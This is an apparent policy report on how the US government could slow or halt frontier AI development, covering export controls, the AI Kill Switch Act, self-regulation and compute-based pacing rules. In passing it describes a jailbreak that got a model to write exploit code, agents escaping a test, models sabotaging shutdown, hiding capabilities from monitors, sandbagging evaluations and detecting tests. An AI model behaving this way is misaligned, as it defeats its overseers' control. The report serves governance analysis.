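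Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, criticised the administration on the day of the signing, arguing that renaming AI would do nothing about the possibility that systems were advancing faster than their safeguards (Gatz, 2026, *Warner Warns AI Risks 'No Longer Theoretical'*). He had asked Congress in mid-September to pass safety standards by the end of the year, but he is not calling for a halt. He considers talk of human extinction "over the top" and worries more about swarms of AI agents taking over a bank, a water system or a hospital.

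The White House said the new name was meant to capture the technology's promise and "rapidly advancing capabilities." For safeguards, the administration is relying on the Accord, with the Force to follow it up. This meets part of Warner's objection, because internal controls and audits could catch a dangerous model before it does harm. But he wanted a law, and companies can still abandon the Accord. He had also held back from endorsing a bipartisan bill because much of it concerned reports after an incident. Michael's reporting system has the same limitation if companies use it only after something has gone wrong.

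### How far this answers the July request

Since July the government has provided some institutions that the employees' international project might use. The Force gives labs an official group to deal with, the Accord commits competitors to meet about standards, and external auditors could gain experience that would later help them check compliance with a limit.

But nobody has assigned any of these bodies to work on pacing. Neither the four layers nor the December milestones include a way to measure how much AI systems are accelerating research, or a procedure for deciding when a slowdown is justified. The science advisers could take up both questions under "model control and accountability", though their announced subjects do not require them to.

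The Accord's signatories are also all American, and the White House did not invite any European companies, according to Stan. OpenAI hoped to work with the open-source community, but the companies made no separate commitments about open-weight models. Trump told the Force to consult AI companies and public interest groups, but it is unclear whether that will include smaller open developers.

### A self-regulatory organisation for AI

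Clayton may let the industry set up its own organisation to write safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). He knows this model from finance, having chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, from 2017 to 2020.

The best-known American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit organisation funded largely by the brokerage firms it oversees. FINRA writes rules for those firms, inspects them, and can fine, suspend or expel them. An organisation like this can draw on the industry's knowledge and save the government some of the cost of supervision.

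FINRA's authority rests on the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which Congress amended in 1938 to allow for associations like FINRA. Most firms that trade securities for the public have to join, so they cannot leave over a rule they dislike and continue that business. The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, and it can overturn FINRA's penalties and discipline FINRA for failing to enforce the rules.

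An AI organisation founded on the Accord alone would have none of this. Companies can decline to join, as Microsoft and Amazon already have. The Force could offer advice and apply political pressure, but it has no statutory power to approve the organisation's rules or make a developer obey them. FINRA can expel a firm without losing much of the industry because it oversees thousands. An AI organisation might have only six members, and expelling OpenAI or Google would leave one of the most important developers outside its rules.

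The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that even the meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development. An organisation that told its members to delay their models would be a more obvious target for such lawsuits than one that told them how to test them.

Graham Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Even without a new law, an AI industry organisation could fill such a role by writing the missing audit standards, training evaluators and helping companies learn from each other's incidents. Enforcing a limit on development would be much harder, because the company with the most to gain from breaking the limit would risk little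 more than its membership.

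## What legal powers could compel a developer to slow down or stop?

A company can leave the Accord at any time, but it faces legal penalties if it defies a binding government order. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic such an order in June 2026, more than three months before the Accord. Anthropic had to withdraw its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for about 18 days.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

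Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June as versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The order followed within about a day, as Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*.

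Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including people who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody within hours.

The government and Anthropic disagree about whether this was necessary. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only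 verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

Anthropic later reported that GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that even its much weaker Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit code. The company was testing its own defence, but outsiders can check the claim because these models are widely available. If it is correct, the order did little to keep this capability from attackers.

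To restore access to the models, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stops the technique Amazon found more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Lutnick let selected partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Less than a month earlier, Trump had signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement.

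Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models, Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. It promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for government research. The government therefore gained more cooperation through the suspension than it asks of any developer under Executive Order 14409. The suspension did not forbid Anthropic to train its next model, although excluding foreign employees for a long time could have slowed the company's research.

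### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 began on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy had raised concerns about the model, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (Kundu, 2026). *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited its preview to about 20 partners.

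It is unclear how much control the government had over the list of partners. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) reports that Altman told staff officials would be "approving access customer by customer". That amounts to licensing. But OpenAI's public account, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), could mean only that the company told officials who the partners were.

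The Commerce Department approved a wider launch of GPT-5.6 after CAISI ran additional tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. Officials had made a request rather than issued an order, so there was nothing for a court to review.

### The federal powers that already exist

No federal statute gives an official a general power to limit how fast a company develops AI. The government would have to adapt laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

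| Power | Who can invoke it | Training and internal use | Public release | Access by foreigners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Commerce Department | Only by excluding foreign staff | Indirectly, as in June | Strong case for weights, doubtful for remote use |
| Defense Production Act | President | Reports on training, priority for defence contracts | No clear power to forbid it | No specific power |
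| Emergency economic powers | President, usually through the Treasury or Commerce | Only where foreign interests are involved | Only where foreign interests are involved | Some, but not over "informational materials" |
| Procurement | Pentagon and other agencies | Through contract conditions | Through contract conditions | Through contract conditions |
| Consumer protection | Federal Trade Commission | Demands for information | Orders against unfair or deceptive practices | Limited |

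### Is using a model from abroad an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department doesn't have to consult the public first. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips. June was the first time it had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

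Export law covers technology as well as physical goods. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using Fable fits this rule, because users receive answers to their questions but never see the model's weights, architecture or source code. The department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these regulations. Its letter also cited a provision on military-intelligence users from particular countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to foreigners from every country.

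The government could reply in two ways. First, it could argue that access to the model might amount to a release in practice, because foreign companies could use it for distillation. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though engineers can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. Second, Rozenshtein suggests that some of the model's answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information needed for a cyberattack. That argument would support blocking dangerous answers, but banning the whole model would also require evidence that Anthropic's filters didn't work.

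In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless (2026) makes the case for the order, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that when officials fear a dangerous release, it is prudent to stop it first and settle the technical dispute later. This is a good reason to act quickly, but it doesn't establish that a release has taken place. The House of Representatives seems to have had doubts too, since in January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the use of controlled technology from abroad.

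Model weights are easier to classify as technology. The Biden administration put some on the export control list, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded that rule in May 2025. A new rule could stop a lab from sending weights overseas. It would hardly affect customers who use a model on the lab's servers, but it could prevent foreign researchers from doing their work. That would slow development, but it could also delay safety fixes that need the same researchers.

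Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic, sued the government over the export controls on 23 June. Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the usual court review of agency action, so challengers usually have to argue that officials exceeded their statute or violated the Constitution. The controls ended a week after Legion sued, so the case is less likely to settle whether such controls are legal. The government also learned that a legally doubtful order can be effective until a court rules on it.

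### Defence production, emergencies and government purchasing

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to give defence contracts priority over other work. In principle, the government could order a cloud provider to run enough defence jobs to leave a lab with less compute for training. But the law is meant to increase the supply of things the country needs, and a court might object if officials used it mainly to hold a company back. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

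The Defense Production Act is more useful for finding out what labs are doing. Biden used it in Executive Order 14110 to make companies report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. A president could try to restore this requirement without a new AI law, as long as Congress keeps renewing the act. Officials would then know about large training runs before the finished models reached CAISI.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared a national emergency block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The threat has to come largely from abroad, so the act is poorly suited to restraining an American lab that trains a model at home. The Treasury already uses this power to restrict some cloud services to Russia, according to the Harvard Law Review. But Congress has barred the president from using the act to regulate "informational materials", which may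 include an AI model's answers. The Supreme Court also read the act narrowly in February 2026, holding that it did not authorise tariffs.

Procurement lets the government refuse to buy from a developer or attach conditions to a contract. It could, for example, buy only from labs that report their internal use of automated research. A lab that earned little from the government could decline, unless officials also pressured its other customers. The Pentagon tried such pressure in March 2026, when it labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company sought limits on how the military used its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that companies using Anthropic's models could no longer do business with his department. Anthropic sued, and a judge threw out the directive, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). The company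 was still in court against the Pentagon at the end of June.

### The Federal Trade Commission

On 30 September, the day after the Accord, an FTC official confirmed the commission's inquiry into AI companies. The commission can demand documents and testimony under its general authority over unfair and deceptive business practices, so it could ask how a lab contains its agents and uses them internally. The answers would help with pacing even if the inquiry ended without a penalty.

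To order a company to change its behaviour, the FTC has to show that a practice is deceptive or unfair. Breaking a public promise, such as one in the Accord, may count as deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. An agent breaking into a bank might meet this definition, but very fast research alone probably would not, because nobody has yet been harmed.

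The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can impose severe remedies. In 2021 it made the photo app Everalbum delete facial-recognition models built with users' pictures. But its orders have to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to have "reasonable" data security, because the order didn't say what the company had to do. An order to develop AI at a reasonable speed would have the same defect.

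### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in July that would give the Department of Homeland Security an explicit power to shut models down. They introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, before the disclosure.

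It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of compute, valued at market cloud-computing prices. A company falls under the law if it offers such a system through a hosted service or similar mechanism and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Companies that offer their systems only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. Homeland Security would have to update these definitions every year.

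Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off its users and shut it down. They would also report serious incidents within 15 days. The secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that one of four things had happened:

- the model sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- its unintended behaviour killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage
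- it hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system
- it pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

The company would have to obey at once. It would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider and 60 days to petition a federal appeals court. A request to the secretary would not suspend the order, and would fail automatically if the secretary did not answer within five days. Ignoring an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million.

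A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could tolerate paying $20 million a day for a short delay. The secretary could also refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to intervene, and the company would find court intervention much harder to ignore.

The bill would fill a gap, since no current law guarantees that a lab can switch off its own model. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu quotes Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who thinks the requirement would speed up adoption because customers trust systems that can be stopped. But the bill creates an emergency power and would do little to pace AI development. The steps it lists concern the use of existing models, so the secretary would have no clear authority to stop a lab from training a new one. The bill also would not cover a company with no commercial product, however capable its internal models were.

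The bill may not even have covered the breach that gave it urgency. Its four triggers apply only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents escaped during a test but did their damage on another company's servers. The secretary could argue that the test had ended at that point, and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that it had not.

### Other federal bills and the new Congress

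Rep. Ted Lieu wanted Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) in 2026, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* listed the bill as still in committee in late August. In July, Congress had no consensus on a federal framework for AI, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

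A draft called the Great American AI Act would establish CAISI in law, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and require frontier developers to prepare a risk plan before releasing a covered model. It would also override some state AI laws, which has revived a dispute over whether Congress should do so. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove an earlier moratorium on state AI laws from a larger package, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. The new draft is narrower, but if it replaced stronger state rules with a weak federal standard, officials could still have less power than they do now.

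The Congress elected on 3 November meets in January 2027. The AI Kill Switch Act and other pending bills will lapse if the outgoing Congress doesn't pass them by then, and would have to be reintroduced. The elections did not change who runs the Commerce Department, the Pentagon or Homeland Security, so the president's officials keep the powers they used in June.

### What the states require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, was the first state law specifically for frontier developers. New York and Illinois have followed. The California law's main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, a report on it. They must tell the state's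 emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

These companies must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. This is one of the few US legal duties that apply to a model before its release. But the companies make the assessments themselves, and the law gives officials no power to stop the work if they find an assessment alarming.

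New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, the final law followed California in emphasizing disclosure.

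The state laws could help a federal agency enforce a limit because they create records the agency could check. A state would find it hard to impose a limit itself because labs can move their training elsewhere, and companies could argue that the state was trying to regulate national commerce. In December 2025, Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

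### Could Washington impose pacing now?

Authors at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, claim that Washington could impose pacing now with little preparation. Events in June provide some evidence for this. One letter took two leading models offline within hours, and one request then held back another. Only a few American companies train frontier models, so officials could contact all of them in a day.

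But both cases concerned access to finished models. To make every lab halve the compute it used for automated research, the government would have to know how much each lab was using, define which work counted as research and find a law that allowed the order. It could perhaps demand the figures under the Defense Production Act. None of the powers it has used so far clearly authorises the limit itself, and a lab that expected to lose its competitive position would have a strong reason to challenge the order in court.

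The claim is therefore plausible for a short, crude halt to public access, and for slowdowns that the labs accept voluntarily. It is much weaker for a limit that lasts many months and covers internal research, because judges would have time to intervene and companies would have time to find ways around it. Congress could quickly grant the missing authority in a crisis, but it would have to write the definitions in a hurry.

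### The danger of political misuse

A power to stop a developer can also be used to punish one. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court when the government imposed the export controls. Rasser notes that Emil Michael, who now helps lead the Force, had publicly called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out of his department. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

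This makes it reasonable to suspect retaliation, but some of the evidence counts against it. The government lifted the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had improved its safeguards, and it also restrained OpenAI, with which it had no comparable feud. Rasser's objection would apply even if the government had good motives. He argues that even a sound technical case needs an orderly process, because otherwise officials end up taking one company's word over another's. Amazon's role shows the risk, since the company both invests in Anthropic and develops its own AI models.

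Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale measures how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily people can turn it into a real attack, and how easily they can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would have scored low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same work, and officials who still wanted a worldwide suspension would have had to explain why.

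Rules of this kind reduce the risk of favouritism because a company can object if officials treat a rival with the same score differently. They work less well if the score is secret, like the NSA's benchmark, or if the companies under review design the scale. Officials could also choose a threshold that only one company exceeds. The AI Kill Switch Act would provide an appeal and a report to Congress, but its fourth trigger is so broad that a secretary could apply it to almost any serious misbehaviour by an agent.

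Rasser proposes a permanent agency to review the security of frontier models, with its own emergency powers and safeguards against capture by industry. The agency would apply the same process to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and any other developer whose model raised similar concerns. It could still make political decisions, but it would have to make them against a published standard and a record of how it had treated other developers, neither of which Anthropic had on 12 June.

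## What rules could slow frontier development without halting it?

Officials would have to decide what to limit before they could publish a standard for slowing AI development. The most detailed set of options is the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published on 5 August 2026, about a week after the employees' statement. The group wrote it in less than a week and calls its proposals tentative.

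It describes four rules that the federal government could impose on every frontier developer: a temporary halt, minimum shares of compute for certain uses, an age limit on the models that do AI research, and a ceiling on risk. The group would start with the simplest and move towards rules that work better but are harder to run. It would choose either the compute shares or the age limit, not both.

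### A temporary halt to capability work

In a temporary halt, the government would forbid labs from improving their most capable models, including models that only their own staff use. It could enforce this by letting labs use their compute only to answer outside customers' requests and requiring them to leave any spare chips idle. Labs could still earn money from their existing models, but they could not train new ones. The AI Futures Project sees the halt as a stopgap while officials prepare a rule that would let training resume.

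A lab that expected the halt could stockpile training data beforehand and use it as soon as the halt ended. Its engineers could also keep finding ways to run models with less compute, so the same chips could later run more AI researchers.

Postponing only the large training runs would leave a bigger gap, because researchers would go on improving their algorithms in the meantime, as Lifland (2026) warns in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. The unused improvements, which he calls a "software overhang", could produce a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumed, and rivals could steal them before then.

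Anthropic has provided a small example of slowing development without halting it. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company was delaying pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to strengthen its safeguards, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, which Amodei accepts will make up for some of the delay.

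### Minimum shares of compute

A rule on how labs divide their compute would allow some capability research to continue. The government might require each lab to use at least 70 percent of its compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. Officials would measure how fast capabilities were growing and adjust the percentages, while auditors inside the labs checked how the labs were using their chips.

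Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips. It uses 70,000 to serve customers and 25,000 for safety research, which leaves 5,000, or 5 percent, for training better models, running experiments and operating AI researchers. Safety research can also improve capabilities. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. The AI Futures Project assumes this spillover is equivalent to another 5 percent of the lab's chips, so capability research would advance as if it had 10,000 chips.

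These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the spillover. If it were worth 10 percentage points instead of 5, the lab would have the equivalent of 15 percent of its compute for capability research, one and a half times what the group assumes.

Even so, the cut would be large. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a later proposal from the same group, describes an illustrative lab that spends 64 percent of its compute on capability research and 19 percent on serving customers. Reducing the research share to the equivalent of 10 percent would remove more than four-fifths of that lab's research compute.

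Cutting a large share of a lab's compute would slow its progress by less than one might expect, because each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an explosion in AI capabilities by a year. They don't think a year would be enough to make the technology safe, but they would use it to put a more durable policy in place.

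A lab could get around the customer minimum by having a friendly customer use its model to produce training data, pick out the best of it and sell it back. This would count as serving an outside customer, even though it helped build the lab's next model. The lab could also train on records of ordinary customers' use. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that labs agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on customer data.

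The safety minimum is harder to police, because much research improves both safety and capabilities, and the lab understands its own work better than a regulator does. To address this, the group would make labs publish the results and the code. A lab that used its safety compute for capability research would then pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors.

This incentive is clever but has two drawbacks. Competitors abroad could also read the published work. And if labs had to publish everything, they would avoid testing safety methods on their real production code to protect their secrets, which would make the research less relevant. Labs could withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's architecture, and researchers could ask the auditors for further exceptions. The group would start with a safety minimum of about 5 percent, so that little would be lost if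 labs spent all of it on capabilities. Officials would raise the minimum towards 25 percent once it produced useful safety work.

Larsen and Dean instead count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Their definition includes experiments on algorithms, generating and filtering data, training, and any internal use of models that supports these activities. It gives labs less room to relabel capability research as safety research, although Larsen and Dean admit that it has many edge cases. It could also discourage safety research with commercial value, because that research would count toward the same cap as a lab's work on new models.

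A percentage limit also loosens as a company buys more chips. If a lab had ten times as many chips as today, 5 percent of them would equal half its present stock. To prevent this, officials would have to keep lowering the percentage or set an absolute limit, which the AI Futures Project lists as a possible variation.

### An age limit on research models

The AI Futures Project suggests an age limit under which labs could use a model to conduct or assist AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The government would set the number of months, and auditors would judge whether a particular use counted as AI research.

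Under one such rule, a lab that finished training a model in January could sell it as soon as it was ready, but the lab's researchers could not use it to build a successor until October. The public would have several months to discover the model's strengths and faults before the lab used it to speed up research. The delay would also apply to a model capable of sabotaging research or making its successor loyal to itself.

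The rule would slow a lab more when models were improving quickly, because a nine-month-old model would then be a much worse researcher than the newest one. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should therefore expect the rule to hardly slow labs at all, which makes it a promising compromise. It would also slow progress more than the compute shares would at high levels of capability, and less at low levels.

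The phrase "finished training" is the weak point. One reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's post thought it would be very hard to say when training ends, because labs keep adjusting a model after the main training run. If the nine months began after pretraining, a lab could hold a model for that long and then add the latest skills just before using it. If every adjustment restarted the nine months, a lab that repaired a dangerous fault could not use its model until another nine months had passed. The same reader feared that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on whether the models were aligned.

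Lifland mentions that researchers could also have a newer model do the work outside the company and bring the results back in, and that a lab might use a rival's latest public model for its own research. Exceptions for safety research and monitoring would be sensible, but labs could also use them to disguise capability work. The AI Futures Project would drop the exceptions if labs abused them.

### A ceiling on assessed risk

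Compute and age are only indirect measures of danger, since a lab with few chips may be more reckless than a large one. The AI Futures Project therefore prefers to limit the risk itself in the long run.

The government would set a limit on the chance that a lab's work would lead to catastrophe in a given month. Several independent organisations would examine each lab with the same access as its employees and estimate that chance for the period ahead. A weighted average of their estimates, with the same weights for every lab, would determine whether the lab was under the limit. A lab that stayed under it could develop models as fast as it liked.

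A risk ceiling would reward precautions that a compute rule ignores. Suppose engineers catch a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself. A compute rule would let the lab keep using that model as long as it stayed within its share, while a risk ceiling would give the lab a strong reason to withdraw the model until it had fixed the problem. The ceiling would also give labs a reason to choose designs that are less efficient but easier to monitor. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi is also most interested in this option, though he recognises it is harder to implement.

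The group illustrates the ceiling with a scenario in which AI advances from fully automating coding to outperforming the best human experts at virtually all intellectual work. At full speed, labs would make this advance in 1.5 years, with a 75 percent chance that AI systems irreversibly take power from humans. With a risk ceiling, the chance might fall to about 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China. The group calculates that if there were three frontier companies, each could run an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month.

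A risk of 1 percent a month sounds small beside a total of 40 percent, but it compounds. Each company has a 99 percent chance of getting through a month without disaster. Over 17 months, three companies have to get through 51 such months between them. If the risks are independent, the chance that all 51 go well is 0.99 multiplied by itself 51 times, or about 60 percent:

1 − 0.99^51 ≈ 0.40

The remaining 40 percent is the chance of at least one disaster. The group chose the 75 and 40 percent figures "for the sake of example" and is highly uncertain about both how fast AI will progress and how hard advanced AI will be to control.

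The calculation also shows that under a fixed monthly ceiling, the total risk grows with time. If a slowdown stretched the dangerous period to 30 months and each company still ran a 1 percent risk every month, the total would reach about 60 percent. To keep it at 40 percent, the government would have to lower the ceiling to just under 0.6 percent. A limit on the total risk over the whole period would be safer, because a lab that took longer would not be allowed more risk.

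The AI Futures Project acknowledges that 1 percent is an enormous risk to permit. The Federal Aviation Administration limits the risk of a catastrophic failure in an aircraft to one in a billion per hour of flight. Yet the group thinks labs might struggle to meet even the 1 percent limit, because their models and methods would change so quickly.

A lab could undermine the risk ceiling by winning over its assessors. It would know more about its systems than they did and could press them to accept optimistic assumptions. It could also neglect safety research that would take years to produce results, because the ceiling would cover only near-term risk. Existing outside assessments are of little use as a model, since the best-known one, by the evaluator METR, does not quantify the risk.

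The government could abuse the ceiling too. An official who disliked a company could pressure the assessors, and the company would struggle to prove that their judgment was biased. The Commerce Department's treatment of Anthropic in June makes this a serious objection. A compute rule applies the same percentages to everyone, and corruption is easier to spot when the question is whether a lab used 5 percent of its chips or 20. Until there are assessors whom rival labs trust, compute shares look like the better basis for a binding rule, even though they measure danger less well.

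### What should trigger a slowdown?

Some rules, such as a permanent 10 percent cap on research compute, would apply regardless of later events. Lifland calls this unconditional pacing. Under conditional pacing, a limit starts or tightens only when a specified event occurs, so people who disagree about the present danger may still agree on what would change their minds.

A rule could take effect when models reach a set capability score. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into a single number. In the LessWrong forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) proposes that labs devote a quarter of their compute to safety once models reach 205 on the index. The post puts GPT-6 Astra at 169.

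It is easy to write a score into a rule but hard to know which score is dangerous. As a rough simplification, ptd assumes that danger doubles with every five points. On that assumption, danger would double about seven times before the trigger took effect, which is very late. In response, ptd defends the trigger score as one that labs might accept, but concedes that other plans would require far more of them.

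Labs could also train their models to do badly on the tests that count. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually catch this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks and seeing whether its performance jumped. Auditors could also have AI systems search a lab's records for signs that it had trained the model to underperform.

#### Dangerous-capability tests and coordinated pausing

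A narrower kind of trigger is a test for a particular danger, such as the ability to help make a biological weapon. In 2023 two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett, built a scheme on such tests in *Coordinated pausing*. It is an early version of conditional pacing and has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
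2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause their work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards, possibly with outside help.
5. Work resumes when the model meets a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

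The pause could rest on public pressure, a contract between developers, agreements with a shared auditor, or law. Alaga and Schuett thought the shared auditor offered the best balance between what was desirable and what was feasible. The auditor would test every participant's models in the same way and tell the other participants when a model failed.

Developers who run their own tests can design them so that their models pass. If different auditors use different tests, a company that has fallen behind may want its model to fail, because the failure would stop the leaders and give it time to catch up. The scheme also doesn't define which models are "similar" enough that their developers must pause. A narrow definition would let most rivals continue, while a broad one would let a single bad result stop the whole industry.

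OpenAI's experience with Astra shows that a promise to pause development can depend heavily on the company that makes it. In 2025 OpenAI said that if capabilities reached a "critical" level, it would "halt further development" until strong safeguards were in place. According to thezvi, OpenAI invoked that level for Astra in August 2026 and locked the model down. It also paused its largest training run for a few weeks, as Rodriguez (2026) recounts in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*.

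The trigger therefore had some effect. But the testers found that Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and told OpenAI they could not determine whether it was safe. Rodriguez says OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI's rules also allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A trigger would bind a lab more firmly if someone outside the lab decided when it could resume, and if an inconclusive test counted as a failure.

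#### Signs of automated research

Automated research is a sensible trigger to consider because it was the July signatories' greatest worry. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), an early attempt at such a trigger, recommends four minimum safeguards for when AI agents "significantly automate or accelerate AI development". In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests of models' ability to automate research, alongside tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

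In August, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed the main alternative to a general slowdown. Under its plan, the government would identify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a lab crossed a threshold, officials would encourage it to move compute and staff to serving customers, developing new applications, or making AI and society safer. IFP does not think automation has gone far enough to justify this yet, but it wants CAISI to write the thresholds in advance, along with rules on how closely people must supervise automated research.

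This approach would interfere less with ordinary development than a permanent cap, but it depends on agreement about the evidence. IFP notes that Anthropic's tests suggested its Mythos models had accelerated AI progress, whereas independent measurements by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent acceleration as of August. Officials could therefore disagree about whether the industry had crossed the threshold. They would need figures from inside the labs, such as how much work staff delegate to AI, how often people have to step in, and how quickly the labs make discoveries.

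Security would be a more concrete condition. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin suggests that Congress could forbid a lab from training more powerful models until it had fixed weaknesses that might let China steal its weights. Inspectors could look for those weaknesses without predicting how fast research would accelerate. But a lab with excellent security could still lose control of its models, so this condition would cover only part of the danger.

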